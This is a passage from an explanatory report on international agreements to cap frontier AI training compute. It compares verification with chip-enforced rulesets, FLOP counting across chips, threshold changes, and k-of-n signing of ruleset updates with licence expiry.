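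Separating the outcomes also shows a weakness in verification. Aarne and Petrie assume that a state will start racing once it catches its rival cheating, which makes sense if losing is worth nothing. But a state that thinks the race will probably kill everyone may prefer to lose safely, and a rival that knows this can cheat without setting off a race. In one of Gan's scenarios, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leading country would not resume development even after catching the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. The leader's threat to resume becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous.

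### Which agreement is more stable?

Aarne and Petrie judge that a verification agreement would probably be more stable, mainly because it keeps P(W|D), the defector's chance of winning, low. A state that detects cheating can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. Under a ruleset agreement, it would first have to find a way to remove the restrictions on its chips, and the cheater could use that time to build a lead. Suppose P(W|D) is 0.55 under verification and 0.85 after a secret bypass. With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, defecting is worth 0.74 in the first case and 1.15 in the second. The compute overhang may even make a verification agreement more stable, because a more dangerous collapse gives both sides more reason to avoid one.

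This comparison leaves out how often a state gets the chance to cheat. Under verification, a state can misuse its chips on any day, but under a ruleset it first needs a working bypass. If bypasses are rare enough, a ruleset agreement could last longer, even though each bypass would be more tempting to use.

Deterrence is also a low standard for a red line. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. If a government cheats anyway, through miscalculation or desperation, there is a 68% chance that the advance will not be caught in time.

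Automatic blocking becomes a better choice than verification if a short burst of forbidden work could give one side a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe. If monitoring is close to real time, the burst would have to succeed within perhaps a few hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible in April 2025. States would have good reason to block the work in advance, despite the risk of a bypass, if they came to believe such a burst could succeed or doubted that they themselves would respond to cheating.

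### Leaving and ending an agreement

A state could also leave openly. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally requires every party's consent for one to leave, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. An unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can justify withdrawal, but only under strict conditions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement caught up with its members.

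Several arms treaties let a state withdraw on notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea invoked another in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members do not recognise its withdrawal.

Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI agreement, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead if a rival outside it obtained enough chips and started building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, which gives members more protection from each other, and places duties on the departing state. It also authorises members to act against any country that tries to build superintelligence, inside or outside the treaty, with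 military force as a last resort.

Under a verification agreement, a notice period before withdrawal is one more promise. Chips with a built-in ruleset could enforce it by staying locked until the period ended. If they then unlocked automatically, any state could escape the ruleset by giving notice and waiting. If they stayed locked after the period ended, a state could leave the treaty legally and still be unable to use its chips freely. The drafters have to choose between these outcomes before the chips leave the factory.

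States may also want to end a limit because it has achieved its purpose. Finke surveyed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when that point would be reached. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final months preparing for a burst of training. A rule that relaxed the limit after a period without AI accidents would tempt opponents of relaxation to cause an accident. A council of experts could assess the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its conclusions.

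Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose conditions for raising the compute limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members cannot agree on them after five years, they may extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. A state that wants the limit gone could then refuse to extend the agreement. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date, so deadlock would keep the limit in place.

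Five years may be too long for a voluntary agreement to survive. In Gan's main example, which is a complete pause rather than a cap, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. These results depend on illustrative numbers, but they show how strongly compute growth can affect how long an agreement lasts. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let its council limit annual AI chip production, so that a state that left could not quickly build what the treaty had forbidden.

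## Writing a limit that a chip can check

Chips can block forbidden work, or prove that none took place, only if the limit refers to something the chips can measure. Suppose the states cap the training of any one model at 10²⁵ FLOP, and every new data-centre chip enforces the cap. That cap is a tenth of the limit in the vaccine laboratory's story and equals a threshold in European law. The laboratory's 20,000 chips would reach it on the sixth day of training.

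### What a chip can measure

According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a guarantee processor could read the AI chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, operation counters and power use, depending on where engineers place it. These measurements could show how many operations a group of chips performed, how many chips took part and how much data they exchanged. They might also reveal some kinds of computation, such as the repeated small adjustments that train a model.

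These measurements would seldom show what the work is for, since a model that designs antibodies and one that designs viruses to escape them could run the same code. The harm a model does also depends on how people use it later, which no measurement during training can capture.

Even telling AI training from other work is uncertain. Ansari reports that classifiers can identify it with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation. A classifier with 95% accuracy would also raise many false alarms if only a small share of jobs were AI training. Suppose data centres run 1,000 large jobs, 50 of them AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag about 48 training jobs and about 48 of the 950 others, so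 half of its alarms would be false.

Developers could instead declare every step of a computation, and the guarantee processor could check a random sample of the steps by recomputing them. Petrie and Aarne think research on this approach could bring the biggest breakthrough. But a full record for 100,000 chips would grow by about a gigabyte every second, whereas a FLOP count is small enough for every device to keep a copy. This difference in size is a practical reason to write a limit in FLOP, regardless of how well FLOP predicts danger.

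A limit could also restrict how many chips work together or how quickly they exchange data. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, doubt that this would work for long. Researchers at Google DeepMind have already shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need.

### Counting operations across thousands of chips

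Adding up the counters of all the chips in a building would not give the total for one model, because the chips may be doing several jobs. Petrie and Aarne propose a count that travels with the data:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again, which erases any data left in its memory.
2. The guarantee processor gives the new session an identification number and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log. The log lists every session whose work could have influenced the data, with a separate count for each.
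4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.

The total for a model is the sum of the counts in its log. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If B reported only a total of 3,000, A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. Separate entries for each chip give the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

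The method counts everything that could have influenced the result, including irrelevant work. If a chip spent the morning answering customers' questions and then joined the vaccine run without a restart, the morning's operations would count too. The method can also miss relevant work. If a chip generates failed examples and sends nothing to other chips, its operations don't get added to their logs, even though finding a successful example required generating the failures.

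A developer could try to get around the cap by training a model almost to the limit, copying it out and loading it into freshly restarted chips as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could verify the origin of incoming data, or the chips could block large amounts of data until a set time has passed. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month wait, they calculate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 30 months. Ten stages have only nine waits between them, so 27 months is more accurate, but that is still a long delay. The same wait would hold up the laboratory's new measurements of a virus unless an auditor approved them quickly.

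The count also affects the dispute over the laboratory's second run. A model leaves the chips with a signed copy of its log, so the count for a run that starts from that model can include the earlier operations. An engineer who added this feature only to stop laundering would also settle the dispute in the rival state's favour.

Drafters must also define what counts as an operation. Chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so the same training run can produce different counts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

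### Limits on capability

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they note that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Evaluators could instead test a partly trained model. The draft treaty would let inspectors demand copies of the model during large permitted training runs and pause a run if they found worrying abilities.

Chips could help enforce such a rule by stopping at agreed points until evaluators sign a permission to continue. They might also be able to prove that a required test ran correctly, but people would have to choose the test and decide what counts as a pass. Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests for known dangers cannot rule out unknown ones, so they would use tests to adjust a compute limit rather than replace it. For instance, if a new model matched an older one's scores with a tenth of the computation,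 the limit could come down.

European law already combines the two. According to the text of the AI Act published by Prighter, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but the European Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. Officials can make that judgement for a law that imposes duties, but a chip can block a run only if the judgement is made before the run is finished.

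### Thresholds in laws and proposals

The thresholds in three laws and four proposals differ widely. Koopmanschap and Barten compare those in the proposals, which include Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Law or proposal | Threshold | What it triggers | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission; not used as of April 2026 |
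| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Legislature, with yearly official recommendations due from 1 January 2027; not used |
| New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | A published safety framework and incident reports if revenue exceeds $500 million | Legislature; amendments in 2026 kept the number |
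| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²² FLOP | Ban; approval and monitoring | Technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban; licence | No procedure listed in the comparison |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban; licence | No procedure listed in the comparison |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips halt or slow down severely | Expert panel that meets regularly |

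No state has adopted any of the four proposals, so their procedures have never been used. The bans' thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 1,000, which reflects how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold partly to allow for better algorithms. Developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to the *Summary* published by MIRI, the research institute where Scher and colleagues work.

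The European threshold is the easiest of the three legal thresholds to change. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary" (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). In February 2026 the Commission listed a review among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April it had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

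The stakes rose in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to restrict a model's access to the market and to fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

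People who agree that the number is outdated may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a higher threshold would reduce regulation, while a lower one would account for developers such as DeepSeek needing less computation. The right direction depends on the threshold's purpose, because a threshold meant to single out the few most advanced models has to rise as developers train larger ones, while one meant to stop anyone reaching a particular dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve. The cap on new data-centre chips has the second purpose.

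Scher and colleagues' draft sets out the fullest procedure for changing a threshold. The technical body's Director-General proposes changes, and each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, without a vote. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either country can block approval. The clause does not limit emergency changes to lowering a threshold, so the Director-General could also raise one this way. The technical body may also test new models to see whether the thresholds still make sense, and members review the whole agreement every three years.

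### How a fixed number ages

Three years is a long time between reviews. If efficiency triples every year, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 27 in that time, so a run of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP would match one of 10²⁵ FLOP from when the cap took effect.

The draft treaty takes the tripling from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Later estimates based on benchmark scores have tended to show faster progress, and AI now speeds up the research. METR's figures for Anthropic suggested that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress there by mid-2026. If algorithms improved twice as fast everywhere, efficiency would rise ninefold each year. Tripling is the best-supported single figure, but it is probably low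 for 2026.

The following table shows how much computation would match a 10²⁵ FLOP run from the year the cap took effect.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of the 2024 estimate) | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 5.3 times (fast end of the 2024 estimate) | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²² |
| 9 times (AI doubles the pace) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²² |

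Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around 20 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. They could perform 3.7 × 10²³ in nine months and 1.4 × 10²² in ten days. Some improvements help large runs more than small ones, so the real decline in the number of operations needed may be less steep.

States could build the decline into the cap, for example by having the chips divide it by three every year. This would need no vote or new signature, but the schedule could easily be wrong. If efficiency rose by only 1.8 times a year, the cap would be more than four times too strict after three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A schedule could therefore supplement regular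 reviews but not replace them.

A lower cap is also harder to enforce because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, more organisations own enough chips to break it.

### Abilities that come from outside the main run

Efficiency is only one reason a model can be more capable than you would expect from its FLOP count. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) also names distillation and reinforcement learning, and developers can improve a model's answers after training by letting it use more computation.

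This last method, inference-time computation, lets a model reason for longer or try many solutions and choose the best. None of this computation counts towards a cap on training. Miotti and colleagues would also limit speed, by banning clusters above 10¹⁹ operations a second, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Aguirre would set the limit at 10²⁰, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Such a limit restricts how much reasoning a cluster can do at once, but it applies equally to a data centre that answers millions of simple questions.

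In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Producing the attempts looks like ordinary use of a model, and a developer could label it that way to keep it out of the count. The draft treaty rules this out by defining reinforcement learning as training. California's law likewise counts later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward the original run's total. Petrie and Aarne's log would automatically include attempts whose results flowed back into the model, except those that a chip discarded without sending anything.

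Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model may need little computation because most of the work was done in training the stronger model. The AI Act's recitals count the computation used to generate such training data, but that is usually far less than the computation used to train the stronger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

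A chip cap could also add the teacher's whole training count to the new model's. But because AI-written text is now all over the internet, a strict version of this rule could add the counts of several frontier models to a small model trained on ordinary web pages, and those counts alone could put it over the cap. The drafters would have to decide how much AI-written data a model can train on before the teacher's count is added. Auditors would then have to estimate how much of the training data is AI-written, even when nobody recorded where the text came from.

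### A harmless run blocked and a dangerous run missed

The vaccine laboratory needs more than 10²⁶ FLOP, over ten times the cap. Raising the cap for it would also allow every general-purpose model of that size. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body authorise runs above the ban threshold for purposes such as medical technology, under supervision. Chips cannot detect whether a run is medical research, so reviewers would have to certify each one. They could examine the laboratory's code and data and sign a permission containing a digital fingerprint of both. If the laboratory later replaced the protein data, the fingerprint would no longer match and the chips would stop.

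Work unrelated to AI can also reach the cap. A climate simulation that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second reaches 10²⁵ operations after 116 days. Chips that count every operation would stop the simulation, but exempting simulations would give developers a reason to disguise AI training as one.

A developer could download a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the cap existed, then spend another 5 × 10²³ FLOP on reinforcement learning to make it better at breaking into computer systems. The original model has no log, so once it has passed the waiting period, the chips would count only the new training, which is a twentieth of the cap. Counting the original training too would block this run, but it would also block a hospital from adapting the same model to summarise patient records.

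A lower cap would not solve this. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the laboratory would have to stop after 14 hours, while the developer could still finish. The draft treaty instead sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty. That would stop the developer and probably not affect the hospital. The cap on new data-centre chips needs a similar second limit, though a skilled developer might be able to do a lot with 10²³ FLOP.

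### What the chips should do when a case is unclear

Some cases will fit neither pattern. Data may arrive with no record of its origin, or part of a log may be missing because a chip failed. The ruleset has to specify what the chips do until such a case is resolved.

They could block the work. The draft treaty leans towards this, since it presumes that unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. Blocking is the safest choice if the run is dangerous, but every false alarm stops legitimate work, and a rival could deliberately create doubt to get work blocked.

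Allowing the work and keeping a record is much less disruptive. Petrie and Aarne compare this to an aeroplane's flight recorder, which investigators open only after an incident. Recording suits a rule whose violations people can correct afterwards, but a red line exists because some violations may be irreversible.

Slowing the chips down seems like a reasonable compromise only if the slowdown is drastic. If the laboratory's chips were 10²⁴ operations short of the cap, they would reach it in 14 hours at full speed and in about six days at a tenth of that. An operator could cancel out the delay by using ten times as many chips.

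The chips could also refer the case to people, which is the only option that brings in information about purpose. But reviewers need time, so the chips still have to block, allow or slow the work while they wait. A pause that saves the partly trained model is better than a block, because the run can resume where it stopped. But at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 idle chips would still cost almost $1 million a day.

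For the 10²⁵ FLOP cap, the chips could pause less often by keeping two totals, one of the operations that certainly count and one that also includes the disputed ones. For example, if the laboratory starts from an earlier model, it may be unclear whether that model's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP should count. The run can continue while the higher total is below the cap, because the answer makes no difference until then. When the higher total reaches 10²⁵, the chips pause and refer the case to reviewers. The laboratory would have about four days of training before that point, so it might avoid the pause by asking for a decision on the first day. This works only if the disputed amount is known. Large amounts of data with no recorded origin would still have to wait for an auditor or for the three months to pass.

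## Who may change the rule and how the change reaches every chip

Any cap in FLOP will eventually need correcting, so someone must be able to send the chips a new ruleset, and the chips must be able to reject a forged one. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposed firmware that several governments approve together and renew through regular broadcasts. It predicted that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari still rated joint control of training runs by several signatories as speculative. Nobody had built a prototype or settled what should happen when a signatory fails to respond.

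### From draft to expiry

Suppose five approvers, each a major state or a bloc of states, want to lower the cap on new data-centre chips from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips are running version 7 of the ruleset, and version 8 will contain the lower cap.

Engineers first write version 8 as a file that every approver can inspect. Once the approvers agree on the exact file, each signs it with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. Changing a single character after that would invalidate the signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot use that key to produce one. The factory stores the approvers' public keys in each guarantee processor when it assembles the device.

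The file can reach a data centre by any route, so even chips without an internet connection can receive it. Petrie and Aarne give code for the check that the guarantee processor then performs:

1. It computes a fingerprint of the file.
2. It ignores signatures from anyone who is not on its list of approvers.
3. It counts each approver only once.
4. It tests each remaining signature against the fingerprint and that approver's public key.
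5. It accepts the file as soon as it has found k valid signatures, where k is the number required.

This is called a k-of-n rule, because any k of the n approvers are enough. The check is simple, but a state may suspect that whoever made the guarantee processor has hidden a flaw in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for every chip, and that the chip should lock if the two processors disagree. They think buyers could tolerate this even if it raised the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

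Once the operator installs version 8, the guarantee processor records the version number in protected memory and blocks any older version. This rollback protection prevents a laboratory from installing version 8, proving the installation to the other states, and then returning to version 7 to train a larger model. But it also gives states a reason to delay, because the last state to install version 8 would be the only one still able to use the old cap.

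The compulsory regular updates in the FlexHEG design limit this advantage. A clock inside the device tracks how long each version has left, and the chip locks or falls back to a restricted mode when the time runs out. Petrie and Aarne also describe a variant with separate licences. The chip needs a new licence at regular intervals, and each licence states the oldest version of the ruleset that the chip may run. A device could count its working cycles instead of keeping time, but an operator could then save up permitted use by leaving chips idle.

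A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a command to stop. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that runs out unless somebody renews it.

### The delay before a new rule applies

A chip with a 90-day licence can keep running under an old rule for up to 90 days after a new one is published. Suppose the approvers publish version 8 one day after the vaccine laboratory's 20,000 chips received licences that still permit version 7. The laboratory could use the old cap for another 89 days. In that time its chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train 15 models up to the old limit. If the chips' renewal dates were spread evenly over the 90 days, half of the chips would still be running version 7 after 45 days.

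Shorter licences reduce the delay but make more work for operators, especially in data centres that have no outside connection for security reasons. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such centres could use data diodes, devices that let data in but not out. Each update specifies its own lifetime, so the approvers can vary it. Aarne and Petrie would start with a lifetime of about one month, while engineers are still finding bugs, and lengthen it as the firmware becomes more reliable. If AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes, the approvers could shorten it again.

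### Who can block a change and who can be outvoted

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, every approver must sign a new ruleset. Each update lasts about three months. If the approvers cannot all agree on a new version, a smaller share of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

Unanimity protects each approver from the rest, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can become. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and the five approvers would prefer caps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20 × 10²⁴. Four of them want a lower cap, but the fifth can veto any reduction. If four signatures were enough, those four could lower the cap to 8 × 10²⁴, after which one of them would oppose further cuts. If three were enough, the three who prefer the lowest caps could bring it down to 4 × 10²⁴.

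The most cautious approver can likewise veto a proposal to loosen the cap. Requiring unanimity therefore favours the existing cap, whatever it is, which is a reason to start with a cautious one. Adding approvers makes abuse harder, but it also slows agreement and makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a great deal of risk.

Under a k-of-n rule, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block a change. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with n − k votes could block one alone, but that is one vote too few. If a change needs four of five votes and one state refuses, the other four can still pass it. A state that accepted n − k votes in a negotiation, believing they gave it a veto, would not have one.

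If a state has no veto, the others could slow down a type of chip that only it uses, or threaten to do so until it shares its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on vetoes. They suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. They also see an argument for letting a large majority overrule a single state, because this could stop one country from becoming too powerful. States might accept this if they could not tell in advance which of them the others would want to restrain.

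Countries that cannot agree on who should approve changes have another option, which Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. An owner locks its own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period, and the device proves to others that the owner cannot remove the lock. Two rivals could take turns locking some of their chips, so neither had to restrict all of them first. They could also promise to renew well before the period ended, so a missed renewal would be a warning. This gives nobody power over another state's chips, but any state can let its commitment lapse, so the method suits a temporary pause better than a permanent red line.

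### Stolen keys and deadlock with five approvers

Attackers who steal enough of the approvers' keys could change the rules themselves. Suppose they have a 5% chance of gaining control of each key, and each approver has a 10% chance of withholding consent from an update the agreement needs. Assume for now that these events are independent.

Attackers capture the ruleset if they control at least k keys. With n approvers and a probability c for each key, the chance of this is

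P(capture) = Σ C(n, i) · cⁱ · (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers out of n. For four of five, the chance that attackers control exactly four keys is 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95, or about 0.00003, and the chance that they control all five is far smaller. Deadlock requires n − k + 1 refusals, which is two in this case. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 0.33. That leaves about 0.08 for a deadlock.

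| Signatures needed | Refusals that block a change | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock | Chance of at least one deadlock in four updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 8% | 29% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 41% | 88% |

The best rule depends on how much worse a capture would be than a deadlock. On these figures, four signatures are better than three only if a capture would do more than about 65 times as much harm as a deadlock, and five are better than four only if it would do more than about 11,000 times as much. A capture that let somebody build an uncontrollable system might well be more than 65 times as harmful. It is much less likely to be 11,000 times as harmful, since a deadlock can also be catastrophic if the cap has become too loose.

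A system that needs unanimous consent every three months also needs a way to extend the old rules, as the last column shows. Without one, the chips would probably lock within a year. If any three approvers could extend the current version, the chips would lock only if at least three refused the extension. On the same assumptions, the chance of that is 0.9% each time. Shorter lifetimes give approvers more chances to refuse. With 12 updates a year instead of four, the chance of at least one deadlock under a four-of-five rule rises from 29% to 64%.

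### When one deception reaches every signer

The $1.5 billion Bybit theft of February 2025 shows that assuming signers are independent can be misleading. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three people had to approve a transfer from the exchange's offline wallet. The thieves got these approvals without stealing the signers' keys.

All the signers used the same signing page, from an outside company called Safe. According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers had tricked one of Safe's developers earlier that month and taken over the developer's computer. They then altered the page to display a routine transfer. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the signers were really approving a new code address for the wallet, which used the proxy pattern, and that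 the code at that address gave the attackers control. According to an account in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers could have noticed the difference on a separate hardware device but approved the change without verifying the full details there.

The five approvers of a chip ruleset could share a weakness if they used the same signing software, hired the same security firm or relied on the same AI model to review the code. Suppose a single attack has a 1% chance of deceiving all five, and the earlier figures otherwise apply. The chance of capture under a four-of-five rule then rises from 0.003% to about 1%. In that case, making the approvers less alike reduces the danger far more than requiring a fifth signature.

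Each approver could build the ruleset file from the published source code on its own equipment, then compare the file's fingerprint with the fingerprint it is about to sign. The guarantee processor's designers already want its code to be open, which would make this possible. The approvers would also need separately written signing software and staff willing to hold up an update when the fingerprints differ. A mandatory wait before the change took effect would give others time to notice a deception, but would also delay urgent fixes.

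Refusals may not be independent either. If two of the five approvers are allies who always vote together, the chance of deadlock under a four-of-five rule rises from 8% to about 13%, because the pair can block any change. Under unanimity it falls from 41% to 34%, because there are only four separate decisions. Knowing which states usually side with each other therefore helps a designer choose k.

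### Hold-outs and secret extensions

An expiry date gives far more leverage to a state that withholds its approval. If every approver had to sign the new version and nobody could extend the old one, one state could make its demands in the final week, when every chip under the agreement was about to stop. A state with a secret bypass could do even more damage, because its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept working.

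Letting a majority extend the current version takes away most of this power, but it also favours approvers who prefer the existing rules. If one approver refuses to lower the cap, the others will probably extend version 7 rather than let their chips stop. The cap then stays at 10²⁵ FLOP, as the hold-out wanted. The approvers could agree to allow at most two extensions in a row, but that would only postpone the threat of a shutdown.

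Extensions also allow a new kind of cheating. Suppose all five approvers sign version 8, and one of them then secretly signs an extension of version 7 for a hidden data centre. If a single signature is enough for an extension, the chips there will accept it and keep applying the old cap, because they cannot detect that version 8 exists. Aarne and Petrie describe three remedies, each with a drawback.

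The approvers could require more signatures for an extension. This also protects against theft, since there is a 23% chance that attackers control at least one of five keys but only a 0.12% chance that they control three. But it gives hold-outs back some of their power. With only three approvers, a majority is two, so any two can refuse to extend the rules and make demands on the third. Some people might welcome this if the two demanded greater safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

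Chips could also give other states proof of which version they are running. Rollback protection would then prevent a chip that had passed the check from returning to version 7. But nobody can check chips that a government has reported as lost.

The third remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two versions for the same period. This addresses the cause of the problem, which is that an approver can easily prove that it signed something but has trouble proving that it did not. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. The approver must not have another copy of the key, because it could use that copy to sign in secret. But without a copy, a broken device could leave the approver unable to sign, which makes deadlock more likely.

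The veto could also be a good thing. AI development could endanger everyone, so perhaps it should continue only while every major power consents. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more workable if the veto applied only to chips for research and development. Hospitals and businesses could then keep using existing models during a dispute.

### A baseline ruleset after expiry

Whether people can keep working depends on what the chips do when their rules expire. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system. Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which a chip runs at 1% of its normal performance once its license expires. At that speed, the vaccine laboratory's 20,000 chips would take about 19 months instead of six days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

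A baseline ruleset is more selective. When a device's rules expire, it falls back to a restrictive set of uses that are always permitted. Petrie and colleagues compare this set to a bill of rights, because no approver can take these uses away. The ruleset could allow any computation on a small group of chips, as long as the group's outside connection was too slow for it to join a larger cluster. It could also allow tasks that the authorities had signed as safe, such as running a named model with its safeguards in place or running a common scientific simulation.

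Such a baseline would ease several of the earlier problems. Hold-outs would have less bargaining power, and extensions might not need a separate procedure. An outvoted state could refuse the new ruleset and still use its chips for most ordinary purposes, which might persuade some states to give up their vetoes. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips that only run finished models could stay on the baseline permanently, so their owners would need a licence only for development. Major states would still be unlikely to accept a system that could exclude them from frontier research indefinitely.

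The drawback is that nobody can reliably correct a baseline. Approvers who could force owners to install a new one could also take away the protected uses. A security flaw would therefore remain until the owners chose to fix it, and owners who benefited from it would have no reason to. A signed model may also turn out to be more dangerous than its approvers thought. And if each state could approve tasks for its own chips, it could use the baseline to escape the international rules.

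The right baseline is also hard to set. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline weakens the limit, while a very strict one is hardly better than a shutdown. The right level also changes over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a chip running at 1% of its speed could do after three years what required 27% at the start. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early devices, so the first versions will probably need to rely on extensions.

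### Rules about future rules

An update can change the list of people who approve future updates as well as the cap. Under a plain three-of-five rule, three approvers could sign a ruleset that removes the other two from the list. The amendment procedure therefore needs more protection than the cap does. For instance, all five approvers could be required to sign any change to the list.

The chips could also reject certain rulesets however many approvers had signed them. For example, they might reject any update that raises the cap by more than a factor of three. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP would then take five updates, or 15 months if the chips accepted only one every three months. This would prevent attackers who captured the keys from quickly abolishing the limit, but it would also delay approvers who discovered that the cap was far too strict.

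Restrictions on numbers are fairly easy to write. It is much harder to write the protection that states would most want, a ban on future rules that favour or harm a particular country. A rule that slows down a certain type of model may apply to everyone on paper but affect only one country's companies, because no others train such models. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anybody could define fairness precisely enough for a chip to check it.

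A ratchet is a restriction that lets the rules change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie discuss one that lets the rules become only more permissive. It needs hardly any new technology, because the designers can leave out forced updates, and owners will then install only updates that give them more freedom. Owners need not fear that a future update will impose abusive demands.

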